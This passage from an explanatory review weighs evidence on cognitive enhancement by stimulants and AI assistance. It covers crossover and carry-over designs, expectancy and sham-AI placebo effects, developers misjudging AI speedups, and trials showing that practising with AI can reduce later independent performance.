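Methylphenidate has the best evidence. Its effect on recall would move an average person ahead of about 67% of people on placebo, and its effects on recall and sustained attention stayed significant when Roberts and colleagues removed any single result. Modafinil's effect on updating was less robust. These averages may be somewhat too high, because 22 papers lacked usable data and many of them reported no effect.

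Roberts and colleagues' data don't justify their conclusion that dextroamphetamine doesn't improve thinking and that researchers can probably rule it out as an enhancer. The drug's overall effect was the same size as methylphenidate's, but the studies were too inconsistent to settle the question, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.47. The interval for sustained attention was even wider, from −0.40 to 2.55. A large general benefit seems unlikely, though, because *Enhancement stimulants* describes a trial of mixed amphetamine salts that could have detected medium-sized effects but found none on numerous measures.

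Newer work suggests that stimulants mainly make people more alert and more willing to work. *Doping in chess* (2026), a German review, attributes memory improvements to better concentration and notes that all the effects are stronger in tired people. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward*, found that people on stimulants had different patterns of activity in brain networks linked to arousal and reward, but not in the networks that direct attention. Stimulants also reversed the effects of lost sleep on school grades.

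### More work and worse choices

Working harder doesn't always produce better results. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults the *knapsack problem*, a packing task. Each person sees 10 or 12 items with different weights and values, and looks for the most valuable combination within a weight limit. An obvious method, starting with the items that have the most value per kilogram, can miss the best combination. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth 60, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth 45 each. The method picks the 6 kg item, which leaves no room for another, but the two 5 kg items together are worth 90. Twelve items allow 4,096 combinations, so people need a system instead of trying them at random.

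Each participant took the three drugs and a placebo in capsules, one at each of four sessions. Compared with placebo, people on methylphenidate spent about 29 seconds longer on a problem and made about six more moves, where a move meant putting an item in or taking one out. On dextroamphetamine, they spent about 19 seconds longer and made seven more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and not significant.

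The extra work didn't help. People found the best combination about half the time, with no significant difference between the drugs and placebo, and the average value of their solutions was slightly lower on the drugs. The value they gained per move fell on all three drugs, which Bowman and colleagues interpret as a drop in the quality of effort. But part of that drop comes simply from making more moves. Someone who reaches the same value in 24 moves instead of 18 gains a quarter less per move, even if they think equally well. Better evidence of lower quality is that the first full knapsack people put together on each attempt had less in common with the best solution when they were on a drug.

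Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, tested 39 male players against a chess program adjusted to each player's strength. Players had 15 minutes in total per game. They spent more time thinking per game on modafinil, methylphenidate or caffeine than on placebo, and they lost more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, none of the three drugs improved the players' results. But when the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, players scored higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo. McClain (2017), in *Proven*, reports gains of 15% for modafinil, 13% for methylphenidate and 9% for caffeine after an adjustment for the slower play.

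Leaving out games lost on time can create an apparent gain by itself. Suppose a player wins 50 games out of 100 both on placebo and on a drug, but loses 3 on time on placebo and 8 on the drug. Without the losses on time, the player has won 50 of 97 games on placebo, or 52%, and 50 of 92 on the drug, or 54%. The drug now seems to help, although the player won just as often without it. This probably doesn't account for the whole 15%, since only 6% of the games ended that way. But adjusting for the length of games has a similar weakness, because the drugs changed how long the games lasted.

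Franke and colleagues wrote, in a passage McClain quotes, that such drugs "do not enhance the quality of thinking and decision-making per time unit". They thought the drugs made players more able or willing to spend time on a decision. That could help in a slow tournament game and hurt in a fast one. One of the researchers, Klaus Lieb, told McClain that the games had been too short and that other studies needed to confirm the result.

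In both trials, the conclusion depends on which outcome is measured. Someone who measured only time on task would conclude that methylphenidate makes people more diligent, while someone who counted only correct solutions or games won would find no effect. Roberts and colleagues used one outcome from each task, so their averages can't show whether people became both slower and more accurate. *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* describes an earlier trial in which modafinil improved planning but lengthened response times, though other studies have not consistently found this trade-off. An AI study can mislead in the same way if it reports only how many tasks people finished or only how good their work was.

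### Who gains most

An average can also hide differences between people. According to one theory, thinking works best at a moderate level of dopamine, so a stimulant should help people whose level is low and push others past the best point. Sambeth and colleagues cite two studies that fit this theory. In one, methylphenidate improved working memory most in people whose working memory was poor to begin with. In the other, people with poor working memory benefited more on a task of learning from reward and punishment.

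Researchers can get the first kind of result even from a drug that does nothing. Any score reflects luck as well as ability, and people with very low scores have, on average, had bad luck that they won't have again. Their next score will tend to be closer to the average, and so will the next score of people who started very high. This is *regression to the mean*. If r is the correlation between two sessions with the same average and spread, then:

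expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

If the average score is 60 and the correlation between sessions is 0.7, people who scored 40 the first time will average 46 the second time, and people who scored 80 will average 74. If they took the drug in the second session, it will seem to have helped the weaker people and harmed the stronger ones. The second study that Sambeth and colleagues cite is harder to explain this way, because the researchers used a different task to identify the weaker people.

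Bowman and colleagues found an extreme version of this pattern. People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. For methylphenidate, the correlation between the two was −0.43. They reject regression to the mean as an explanation because people took the drugs and placebo in random order, but random order doesn't rule it out. Although it keeps luck from favoring the drug or the placebo on average, someone who was lucky on placebo will still tend to do less well in another session, whichever came first.

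A better argument for their conclusion is that the correlation was clearly negative. Regression to the mean pulls people toward the average but not past it, so by itself it would leave a weak positive correlation or none. The negative correlation therefore suggests that something else happened. But the result comes from only 40 people and one unusual measure, so it needs repeating.

In their own trial, Sambeth and colleagues measured how many digits students could remember in a separate training session, a good way to avoid the problem. They concluded that memory span made no difference, but they only checked whether adjusting for it changed the comparison between the groups. To find out who gains most, they would have had to compare the drug's effect in students with short and long spans.

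### Learning on the drug and taking the test without it

That trial is also the closest drug equivalent of a withdrawal test. Seventy-five students had 35 minutes to study four short texts on subjects such as Norse settlements and naval warfare, and took an exam on them 24 hours later. They took one pill before studying and another before the exam, and Sambeth and colleagues randomly assigned them to three of the four possible combinations of drug and placebo. The table shows average scores out of 72.

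| | Exam on placebo | Exam on methylphenidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Studied on placebo** | 37.8 | 40.9 |
| **Studied on methylphenidate** | 39.4 | Not tested |

The lasting gain is 39.4 − 37.8 = 1.6 points, and the benefit of taking the drug only for the exam is 3.1 points. Neither is statistically significant. Sambeth and colleagues conclude that methylphenidate doesn't improve exam performance, but about 25 students per group is too few to show that. The 95% interval for the lasting gain runs from about −4 to 7 points, or −0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. It includes a benefit as large as the one Roberts and colleagues found for recall.

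Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, found a memory benefit that outlasted the drug. Sixteen men tried to learn 72 words on methylphenidate in one session and on placebo in another. When the researchers phoned them 24 hours later, after the dose had worn off, the men remembered an average of 20.7 words from the methylphenidate session and 14.1 from the placebo session. The difference was already 7.7 words 20 minutes after learning, so the drug probably helped the men take in more words rather than forget them more slowly.

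This gain is real and lasting but narrow, because knowing more words from one list doesn't show that the men's memory had improved.

The largest of these learning trials involved children with ADHD, so its results may not apply to healthy adults. In *The Effect of Stimulant Medication on the Learning of Academic Curricula*, Pelham, Altszuler and colleagues (2022) taught 173 children vocabulary and either science or social studies in two three-week phases, one on methylphenidate and one on placebo. On the drug, the children solved 37% more arithmetic problems per minute and broke 53% fewer classroom rules per hour. Psychologists had long expected such improvements to lead to more learning.

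Pelham and colleagues gave the children a vocabulary test on the first day of each phase, on the same pill they would take during the lessons, and again at the end. The children averaged 8.7 out of 20 on the drug and 8.1 on placebo on the first day, and 15.1 and 14.4 at the end. They improved by 6.4 points on the drug and 6.3 on placebo, so the drug helped them a little with taking the test but made no detectable difference to what they learned. Without the first-day test, the higher final score on the drug might have been mistaken for more learning.

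### Why a break works for a drug but not for learning

The Pelham, Repantis, Bowman and Franke studies all used a *crossover design*, in which each person takes a drug and a placebo at different times, usually in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation due to some people being better at the task than others. With the same number of participants, the variance of a crossover estimate is (1 − r)/2 times that of a trial with two separate groups, where r is the correlation between people's scores on the drug and on the placebo. If r is 0.7, the value that Roberts and colleagues assumed when a study didn't report it, a crossover with 40 people is about as precise as a two-group trial with 267.

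The design works only if the first treatment doesn't affect the second session. Researchers try to prevent this effect, called *carry-over*, with a *washout*, a period without the drug. Bowman and colleagues left at least seven days between sessions. The body removes half of the remaining modafinil about every 15 hours, so less than a thousandth of a dose is left after a week. Pelham and colleagues gave the children at least two days off methylphenidate and found that the pill from the first phase didn't predict scores in the second.

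People don't clear what they have learned the way they clear a drug. Take the invented scores from the first section, where people average 60 without AI, 78 when they first use it, and 54 without it after practising with it. Half of them use AI in the first session and nothing in the second, so their average falls 24 points, from 78 to 54. The other half start without AI, and their average rises 18 points, from 60 to 78. The crossover gives the average of these differences, 21 points, although AI adds only 18 to the scores of people who haven't used it before. The lasting loss of 6 points makes the AI look more helpful. If practising with AI had instead raised people's later scores without it by 6 points, the crossover would have given 15, and the AI would have looked less helpful.

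A longer break wouldn't fix this unless people forgot everything they had learned. Pelham and colleagues taught different material in each phase, so children couldn't reuse facts from the first phase in the second. But a student who has learned a better method from an AI, or has stopped trying to work things out alone, will carry that over to new material. Carry-over, which is a source of error for drug researchers, is the lasting gain that a study of AI and learning is meant to measure. The simplest way to measure it is to keep separate groups, as Sambeth and colleagues did.

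## How can expectations and self-assessment distort a measured gain?

A drug trial can hide who got the drug by giving the other participants an identical sugar pill, but people know when they have done a month of memory exercises or spent an hour with a chatbot. People who know they are getting help may try harder, keep going for longer or feel calmer. When participants' beliefs about what a treatment will do change their results, psychologists call the change an *expectancy effect*. If one group in a trial expects more than the other, this effect becomes part of the measured gain. Beliefs can also distort people's later reports of how much the help did for them, which is a problem for anyone who measures the benefits of AI by asking its users.

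### Control groups with lower hopes

Boot, Simons and colleagues argued in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013) that even an active control group doesn't make a comparison fair unless it expects as much improvement as the trained group. Someone who has practised memorizing things for weeks will probably expect to do better on a memory test, while someone who has spent those weeks on crossword puzzles probably won't.

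Boot and colleagues used research on video games to show how serious the problem can be. In several experiments, people who trained on a fast action game improved more on tests of attention and perception than people who played a slower game for the same time. According to the University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies*, they ran two surveys of 200 people each. Participants watched a short video of either the action game Unreal Tournament or one of two common control games, Tetris or The Sims. They then learned what the tests involved and said whether playing the game would make them better at each one. They expected more improvement from the action game on exactly the tests where the experiments had found it.

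Expectations may have caused the improvements, or people may have predicted them well, since it's easy to guess that a game full of sudden attacks exercises quick reactions. If real training and expectation alone would produce this same pattern of results, an experiment with Tetris as the control can't separate their effects.

One remedy is to ask a separate group what they would expect from each activity, then choose a control activity that raises equal expectations. Another is to mislead the control group into expecting more than the trained group does. If the trained group still improves more, expectations can't easily explain the difference. Few researchers even measure expectations. In *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, Masurovsky (2020) reviewed 19 trials with healthy older adults from 2016 to 2018 and found that nine had an active control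 group and only four measured expectations.

### Two flyers for the same hour of training

In 2016 Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues reported an experiment in which everyone received the same training but responded to one of two flyers. According to Masurovsky, one flyer advertised "Brain Training & Cognitive Enhancement", while the other only invited people to email and take part in a study. In the researchers' account, quoted by MindBlog (2016), participants took two tests of fluid intelligence, trained for one hour, and took two more tests the following day. The staff who dealt with them didn't know the purpose of the experiment or which flyer each person had answered.

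According to New Statesman (2016), people who had answered the enhancement flyer gained five to ten IQ points, and the others didn't improve. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so the gain was roughly 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, several times the average for far transfer in trials with weeks of training. The two groups did equally well on the training task, so the training can't explain why only one of them improved.

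It is less clear that expectation produces the gain, because the participants chose which flyer to answer. The groups were similar in intelligence and motivation, but those who answered the enhancement flyer believed more strongly that people can change their intelligence. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* rejects the explanation that this belief, rather than the flyer, produced the gain. The groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. For example, people who hope to become cleverer might concentrate harder on a second test whatever the flyer promises.

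Foroughi and colleagues also checked 19 earlier brain-training studies and found that 17 had openly advertised for people who wanted such training. Randomization puts hopeful people in both groups, so open advertising alone doesn't bias a trial. Bias arises when those in the control group realize they aren't getting what the advertisement promised.

To measure the effect of expectations, researchers have to assign them. Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022) did this with about 125 people in *Expectation effects in working memory training*. Some trained on the n-back task and others on a general-knowledge quiz. In each group, half were told that the training would improve their thinking and half that it would worsen it. The researchers reinforced these expectations by manipulating test questions so that people seemed to be improving or getting worse.

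The negative message only made people neutral, so the experiment compared hopeful people with neutral ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no expected change, people who heard the negative message averaged 4.1, compared with 5.2 for those who heard the positive message.

After training, people with positive expectations did better on a set of ten tests, whichever training they had done. In separate analyses of each test, positive expectations had a significant effect on both tests of reasoning with patterns, while n-back training had no significant effect on either. Claims of far transfer usually depend on fluid-intelligence tests like these.

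The evidence is weaker than it first looks. Parong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.044 for the effect of expectation, but the usual calculation from their figures gives about 0.09. They seem to have halved the p-value because they had predicted which group would do better. Researchers often do this when they compare two averages, but the result of a combined test of ten outcomes doesn't depend on which group did better, so halving is hard to justify. The p-value for the effect of training has the same problem.

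The participants took the tests again after the researchers told them the truth. The trained group still did better than the quiz group, but the difference between hopeful and neutral people was no longer significant. The effect may have faded with time or disappeared when people learned of the deception, or the second test may have missed it. Learning the truth doesn't always remove a placebo effect. *Supporting Visual Working Memory in Healthy Aging* describes a three-week trial in which older adults improved on tests of memory and attention after taking pills they knew were inert, while people who took no pills didn't improve significantly.

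### Separating a treatment from the news of it

The *balanced placebo design* separates what a treatment does from what people believe about it. Researchers vary whether people get the treatment and, independently, whether people think they are getting it. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Told they are getting nothing | Told they are getting the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Get nothing** | 60 | 63 |
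| **Get the treatment** | 72 | 78 |

An open trial, in which everyone knows what they are getting, compares the top left cell with the bottom right one and finds a gain of 18 points. Let Z(g,b) be the average score, where g is 1 if people get the treatment and b is 1 if they believe they are getting it. Then:

Z(1,1) − Z(0,0) = [Z(1,0) − Z(0,0)] + [Z(0,1) − Z(0,0)] + interaction

The treatment alone adds 72 − 60 = 12 points, and belief alone adds 63 − 60 = 3. The remaining 3 points are the interaction, which appears only when people get the treatment and know they are getting it. If an active control group expected exactly as much as the treated group, both groups would be in the right-hand column, where the difference is 78 − 63 = 15.

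The drawback of this design is that researchers have to deceive people in two of the four groups, those who get no treatment but believe they do and those who get a treatment without knowing it (*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*).

*Expectation for stimulant type modifies caffeine's effects on mood and cognition* describes a variation on this design. College students took either caffeine or a placebo, and expected either caffeine or Adderall, a brand of mixed amphetamine salts. Those who expected Adderall felt more high than those who expected caffeine, and did better on a working-memory test. The effects tended to be strongest in students who took caffeine and expected Adderall, perhaps because they could feel that they had taken something. The working-memory test was only one of several cognitive tests. Every student expected a stimulant, so the experiment can't show what would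 happen to people who expected none.

The design also works for mental exercises. Fuhr and Werle, in *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, gave students either mental training based on hypnotic suggestions or a philosophy lecture, and told half of each group that their session was effective. According to *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement*, neither the training nor the information changed how well the students performed. In another experiment in that review, people heard a tone that would supposedly improve or impair their thinking. Their expectations strongly affected how well they thought they had done, but not how well they did. But the review also describes students who scored higher on a knowledge test because they believed the answers were flashing past too quickly to notice.

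### AI support that doesn't exist

A *sham AI* is a system that researchers present as AI support but that gives none. It belongs in the top right cell of the table, where people get no help but believe they do. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people 45 seconds to unscramble each word. They told some participants that an AI was reading their stress from their webcam and adjusting the difficulty to suit them, but the difficulty never changed.

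In the second of two experiments, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with it and 21.1 without it, but solved a little over 24 (about 61%) in both conditions. Afterwards they still thought they had done better with the AI. The results don't rule out a small real benefit, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 6 percentage points.

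People who expected a larger benefit from the AI tended to solve more puzzles with it, with a correlation of 0.28. Kosch and colleagues see this as partial evidence that expectations affect performance. But the study didn't assign people their expectations, and they made their second prediction after doing 40 puzzles. Someone who found the first set tiring, or was starting to improve by the end of it, could have correctly predicted how their performance would change without the expectation affecting it.

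Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, found that people performed slightly better with a sham AI switched on. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to show which of two letters it was. They wore electrodes that supposedly let the AI adapt the pace to their stress. They responded in 604 milliseconds on average with the AI on and 611 with it off, and got 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. That is between one and two more correct answers out of 200. Participants estimated the difference at about 13, averaged over their estimates before and after the task.

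Kloft and colleagues told half the participants that the AI made people perform worse and feel more stressed. These participants still expected to do better with it on average, and they showed the same small improvement. In a follow-up survey, some people had to show they understood the negative description before continuing. They did not predict more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster.

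Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and their response times improved no more than the doubters' did. If expectation produced the improvement, people who believed more should have improved more. Participants may have misreported their beliefs once they knew about the deception, but the 7-millisecond difference could also have a cause other than expectation.

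The most recent of these experiments, reported in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), had 28 students click on targets with the same ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions: a normal mouse, one with predictive AI, and one with AI that responded to signals from the body. The researchers measured *throughput*, which combines speed and accuracy. The difficulty of reaching a target of width W at distance D is log₂(2D/W) bits, so a target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of 4 bits. Someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 5 bits per second.

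The students' expectations rose from 3.6 on a 7-point scale with the normal mouse to about 5.6 with either AI mouse. Their throughput didn't differ significantly, at 5.54 bits per second with the normal mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the two supposed AI mice. Neither did error rates, workload or usability ratings. Some students still described the predictive mouse as smoother or faster, and none of them suspected deception.

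These results disagree less than they seem to. Kloft and colleagues found that people responded about 1% faster, and the largest difference in mouse throughput was also about 1%, which a trial with 28 people could easily fail to confirm. So the evidence supports the view that AI labels strongly affect what people expect but have a very small effect or none on performance. An effect this small can't explain an uplift of one standard deviation, though it could be a noticeable part of an uplift of 0.1 standard deviations.

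All three experiments used short, simple tasks that left people little choice about how to work. Expectations may matter more in tasks like writing a report or fixing a program, where people can give up early or carry on for another hour. This is hard to test with a sham chatbot, because users would soon notice it wasn't helping.

### Should researchers try to remove expectation?

Participants in AI trials usually know whether they have the AI, because they have to talk to it to do the task. Some experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested partial remedies, such as not telling graders which group produced each piece of work. This prevents graders from favoring the AI group but doesn't change what participants believe. Researchers who compare two AI models can hide the assignment more easily, by giving both groups the same chat window and not saying which model is behind it.

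The alternative is to treat expectation as part of realistic AI use. A company that buys an assistant for its staff will tell them about it, and their enthusiasm or distrust will affect how they use it. A trial in which people didn't know they had the assistant would leave out this effect, so it wouldn't measure what will happen when the company introduces the assistant.

This argument is good when the participants' expectations resemble those of the people who will later use the AI. It is less convincing when researchers treat the uplift as a property of the model, or compare it with the uplift from a trial that described its AI differently. Enthusiasm can also fade after the first few weeks, which a one-day trial wouldn't show.

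The argument also leaves out the control group. Someone who signed up hoping to use a new AI but got a search engine may be disappointed and put in less effort. This makes the uplift look larger, but it wouldn't happen in a workplace where nobody had been offered the AI.

Expectations can distort a withdrawal test in the opposite direction. People who have practised with an AI may feel they have lost something when they take a test without it. If they lose confidence and give up sooner, they will score lower than people who never had the AI, even if they have learned just as much. A negative lasting gain could therefore come partly from discouragement rather than poorer learning. Researchers can reduce this risk by telling everyone from the start that the final test will be without AI, and by asking both groups just before the test how well they expect to do.

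### Developers who thought they were faster

One of the clearest cases of people misjudging what AI did for them comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Between February and June 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues ran a trial with experienced open-source software developers, 16 of them according to Fortune. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed.

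The developers predicted that AI would reduce their task time by 24%. AI actually increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had reduced it by 20%.

The developers knew when they had the AI and were confident that it would help, but they worked more slowly with it. A likely reason for their mistake is that a developer can see how long a task took with AI but has to imagine how long the same task would have taken without it.

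The slowdown was measured in particular developers using the tools of early 2025, and it may no longer hold. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger.

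The main reason is that developers expected so much from AI that they avoided working without it. More of them refused to join a trial that would take AI away for half their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some of them too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

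Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would reduce the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of only 10%.

Some of this may have happened in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore not apply to the work for which developers most wanted AI. But holding back tasks doesn't explain their misjudgment if, as the question implied, they were estimating AI's effect on the tasks they had submitted.

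The second trial had other problems that affected its outcome. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. Others ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on something else, so they found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and giving everyone fixed tasks so that developers can't hold any back.

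### Confidence that comes from the tool

The developers misjudged their speed, and people can also misjudge how much they know. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published experiments in which some people searched the internet for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zipper works, while others answered without searching. Those who had searched then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated subjects than the others did. They hadn't looked up those subjects, so new knowledge can't account for the higher ratings. They seem to have mistaken easy access to information for knowledge of their own.

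In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people access to ChatGPT for 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a reference population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People often overestimate their scores without AI too, so AI may not be responsible for the whole error. Participants who knew more about AI were worse at judging how well they had done.

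It is reasonable to feel more confident after consulting an AI that is usually right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, removed this justification by asking questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer.

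In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask one. The second experiment of the series used prepared wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. A later experiment with 812 people also measured accuracy and confidence, and paid some of them 10 cents for a correct answer while taking away 10 cents for a wrong one:

| | Correct answers | Average confidence | Declined to answer |
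|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 29.6 | 17% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 10% | 75.9 | 1% |
| No AI, money at stake | 33% | 37.7 | 21% |
| AI available, money at stake | 17% | 73.5 | 2% |

People who could ask the AI were much less accurate and much more confident. Money made them somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 and got more answers right, but their confidence hardly changed. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and people again almost stopped declining to answer.

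These results show that people's confidence can rise even when AI help makes their answers worse. They don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong. The paper also discusses a study in which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave secretly varied an AI's accuracy. They found that people who consulted the AI when it was wrong were also less accurate but more confident.

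### What self-reports can measure

If confidence can rise while accuracy falls, users' reports that AI has made them better at their work can't establish that it has. The METR developers were experts doing familiar work, and they were wrong even about the direction of the effect when they had just finished the tasks. A lasting gain should be harder to judge, because a person would have to know how well they can now work without the AI, which they may not have tried, and how well they would have worked if they had never used it.

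A larger survey reduces random error, but if most people overestimate the benefit, their average will still be too high. Researchers also can't subtract a standard correction, because the size of the error varies. The METR developers were wrong by 39 percentage points, while the students with the supposed AI mouse expected a benefit but didn't rate their performance any higher afterwards.

Self-reports can still reflect differences in performance between people. In the first experiment by Kosch and colleagues, people who rated their own performance higher tended to solve more puzzles, with a correlation of about 0.4 in every group. They had some idea of how they had done, even though the comparison between conditions misled participants in the second experiment. A manager might learn from such ratings which employees are struggling, but not whether the AI is helping them.

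People's own accounts are the best evidence available for some questions. Only the participants can say what they expected, how hard the work felt or whether they believed a cover story. METR learned from surveys and interviews that developers were holding back tasks, which it couldn't have seen in the recorded times.

Self-reports are also useful alongside a test. Researchers can ask people who practised with an AI to predict their score just before they take a test without it. If people predict 80 and score 54, they have mistaken the AI's ability for their own, and may not realize they need more practice.

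## Do students keep what they gain when they practise with AI?

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports one of the largest withdrawal tests of students, which ran in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The test consisted of four 90-minute sessions with about fifty classes. In each session a teacher went over a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so the exam tested near transfer.

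The researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. The control group had only their textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window for OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, the same model instructed to give hints instead of answers. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The main sample had 839 students. In the table, the score for each GPT system is the control group's average out of 100 plus the system's estimated effect.

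| | Practice, with AI if assigned | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the control group, which had only books. On the exam, which measures the lasting gain, the GPT Base group scored 17% below the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group. Scores were low in every group, so the 17% difference was only 5.4 points out of 100 (95% interval about 1 to 10), or 0.19 standard deviations.

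GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. The interval for that effect runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2, so the average student can't have learned much more from GPT Tutor than from the books. Students who had used GPT Tutor still thought they had done better on the exam because of it, and those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had done worse.

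### A loss after a quarter of an hour

The Turkish students took each exam right after practising. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that also tested people right after they practised. The researchers recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific, a website which pays people to take part in research. Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and the pay didn't depend on how many problems people solved.

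In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, which began with simple sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and ended with three-step calculations. People in the AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone as a test. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%, a difference of −0.45 standard deviations (interval −0.69 to −0.22). People could press a button to skip a problem, and the AI group skipped 20% of the test problems, compared with 11% for the control group.

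This result has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members while the AI group kept nearly all of its own. That alone could produce a large difference. If the 43 people removed from the control group had solved 10% of the test problems, the full control group would have averaged about 57%, the same as the AI group.

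Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 667 people and two changes. First, everyone began with three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved none of them, rather than basing exclusions on the practice problems. As before, they also excluded people who failed an attention check, which brought the total excluded to 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. Second, they gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that everyone had already seen, and removed it at the same moment as the AI, so that any disruption from a sudden change of screen would affect both groups.

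The AI group now solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. The effect was −0.20 standard deviations (interval −0.36 to −0.03), less than half its earlier size. Because both changes were made at once, the experiment can't separate their effects, but the uneven exclusions are the more likely reason the effect shrank. The AI group skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

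The third experiment used reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college admission test. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5 and then three alone. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%, an effect of −0.42 standard deviations. Only 168 people were left after exclusions, and the interval runs from −0.73 to −0.11, so the true loss could be as small as the one in the repeated fraction experiment. Still, the finding shows that the loss isn't limited to arithmetic, which many adults have long done with calculators.

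### Weeks of practice and later tests

A loss that appears within minutes may be gone by the next day. Two experiments waited longer before testing, but each has a limitation that makes its result harder to interpret.

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed more than 200 chess club members through 12 weeks of training. Everyone played on the same app against a computer opponent matched to their level. The app alerted all players when a position contained an important opportunity, without revealing the move, according to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. Afterwards it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed. The researchers also gave some players, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move at any time.

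Players with the button did better during training games. When they played without AI, they had improved by 30%, compared with 64% for players who had only the alerts, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the difference remained in tests several weeks after training ended. Players pressed the button about 5 times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last, although many said they knew it was bad for their chess.

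Both groups had AI, so the experiment compares two ways of giving AI help. It shows that the button reduced learning, but nobody knows whether the players with the button learned more or less than they would have with a coach and no AI.

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT however they liked, and half had to work without AI, using textbooks, lecture notes, library databases and ordinary web searches. Forty-five days later, the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations (interval 0.24 to 1.12).

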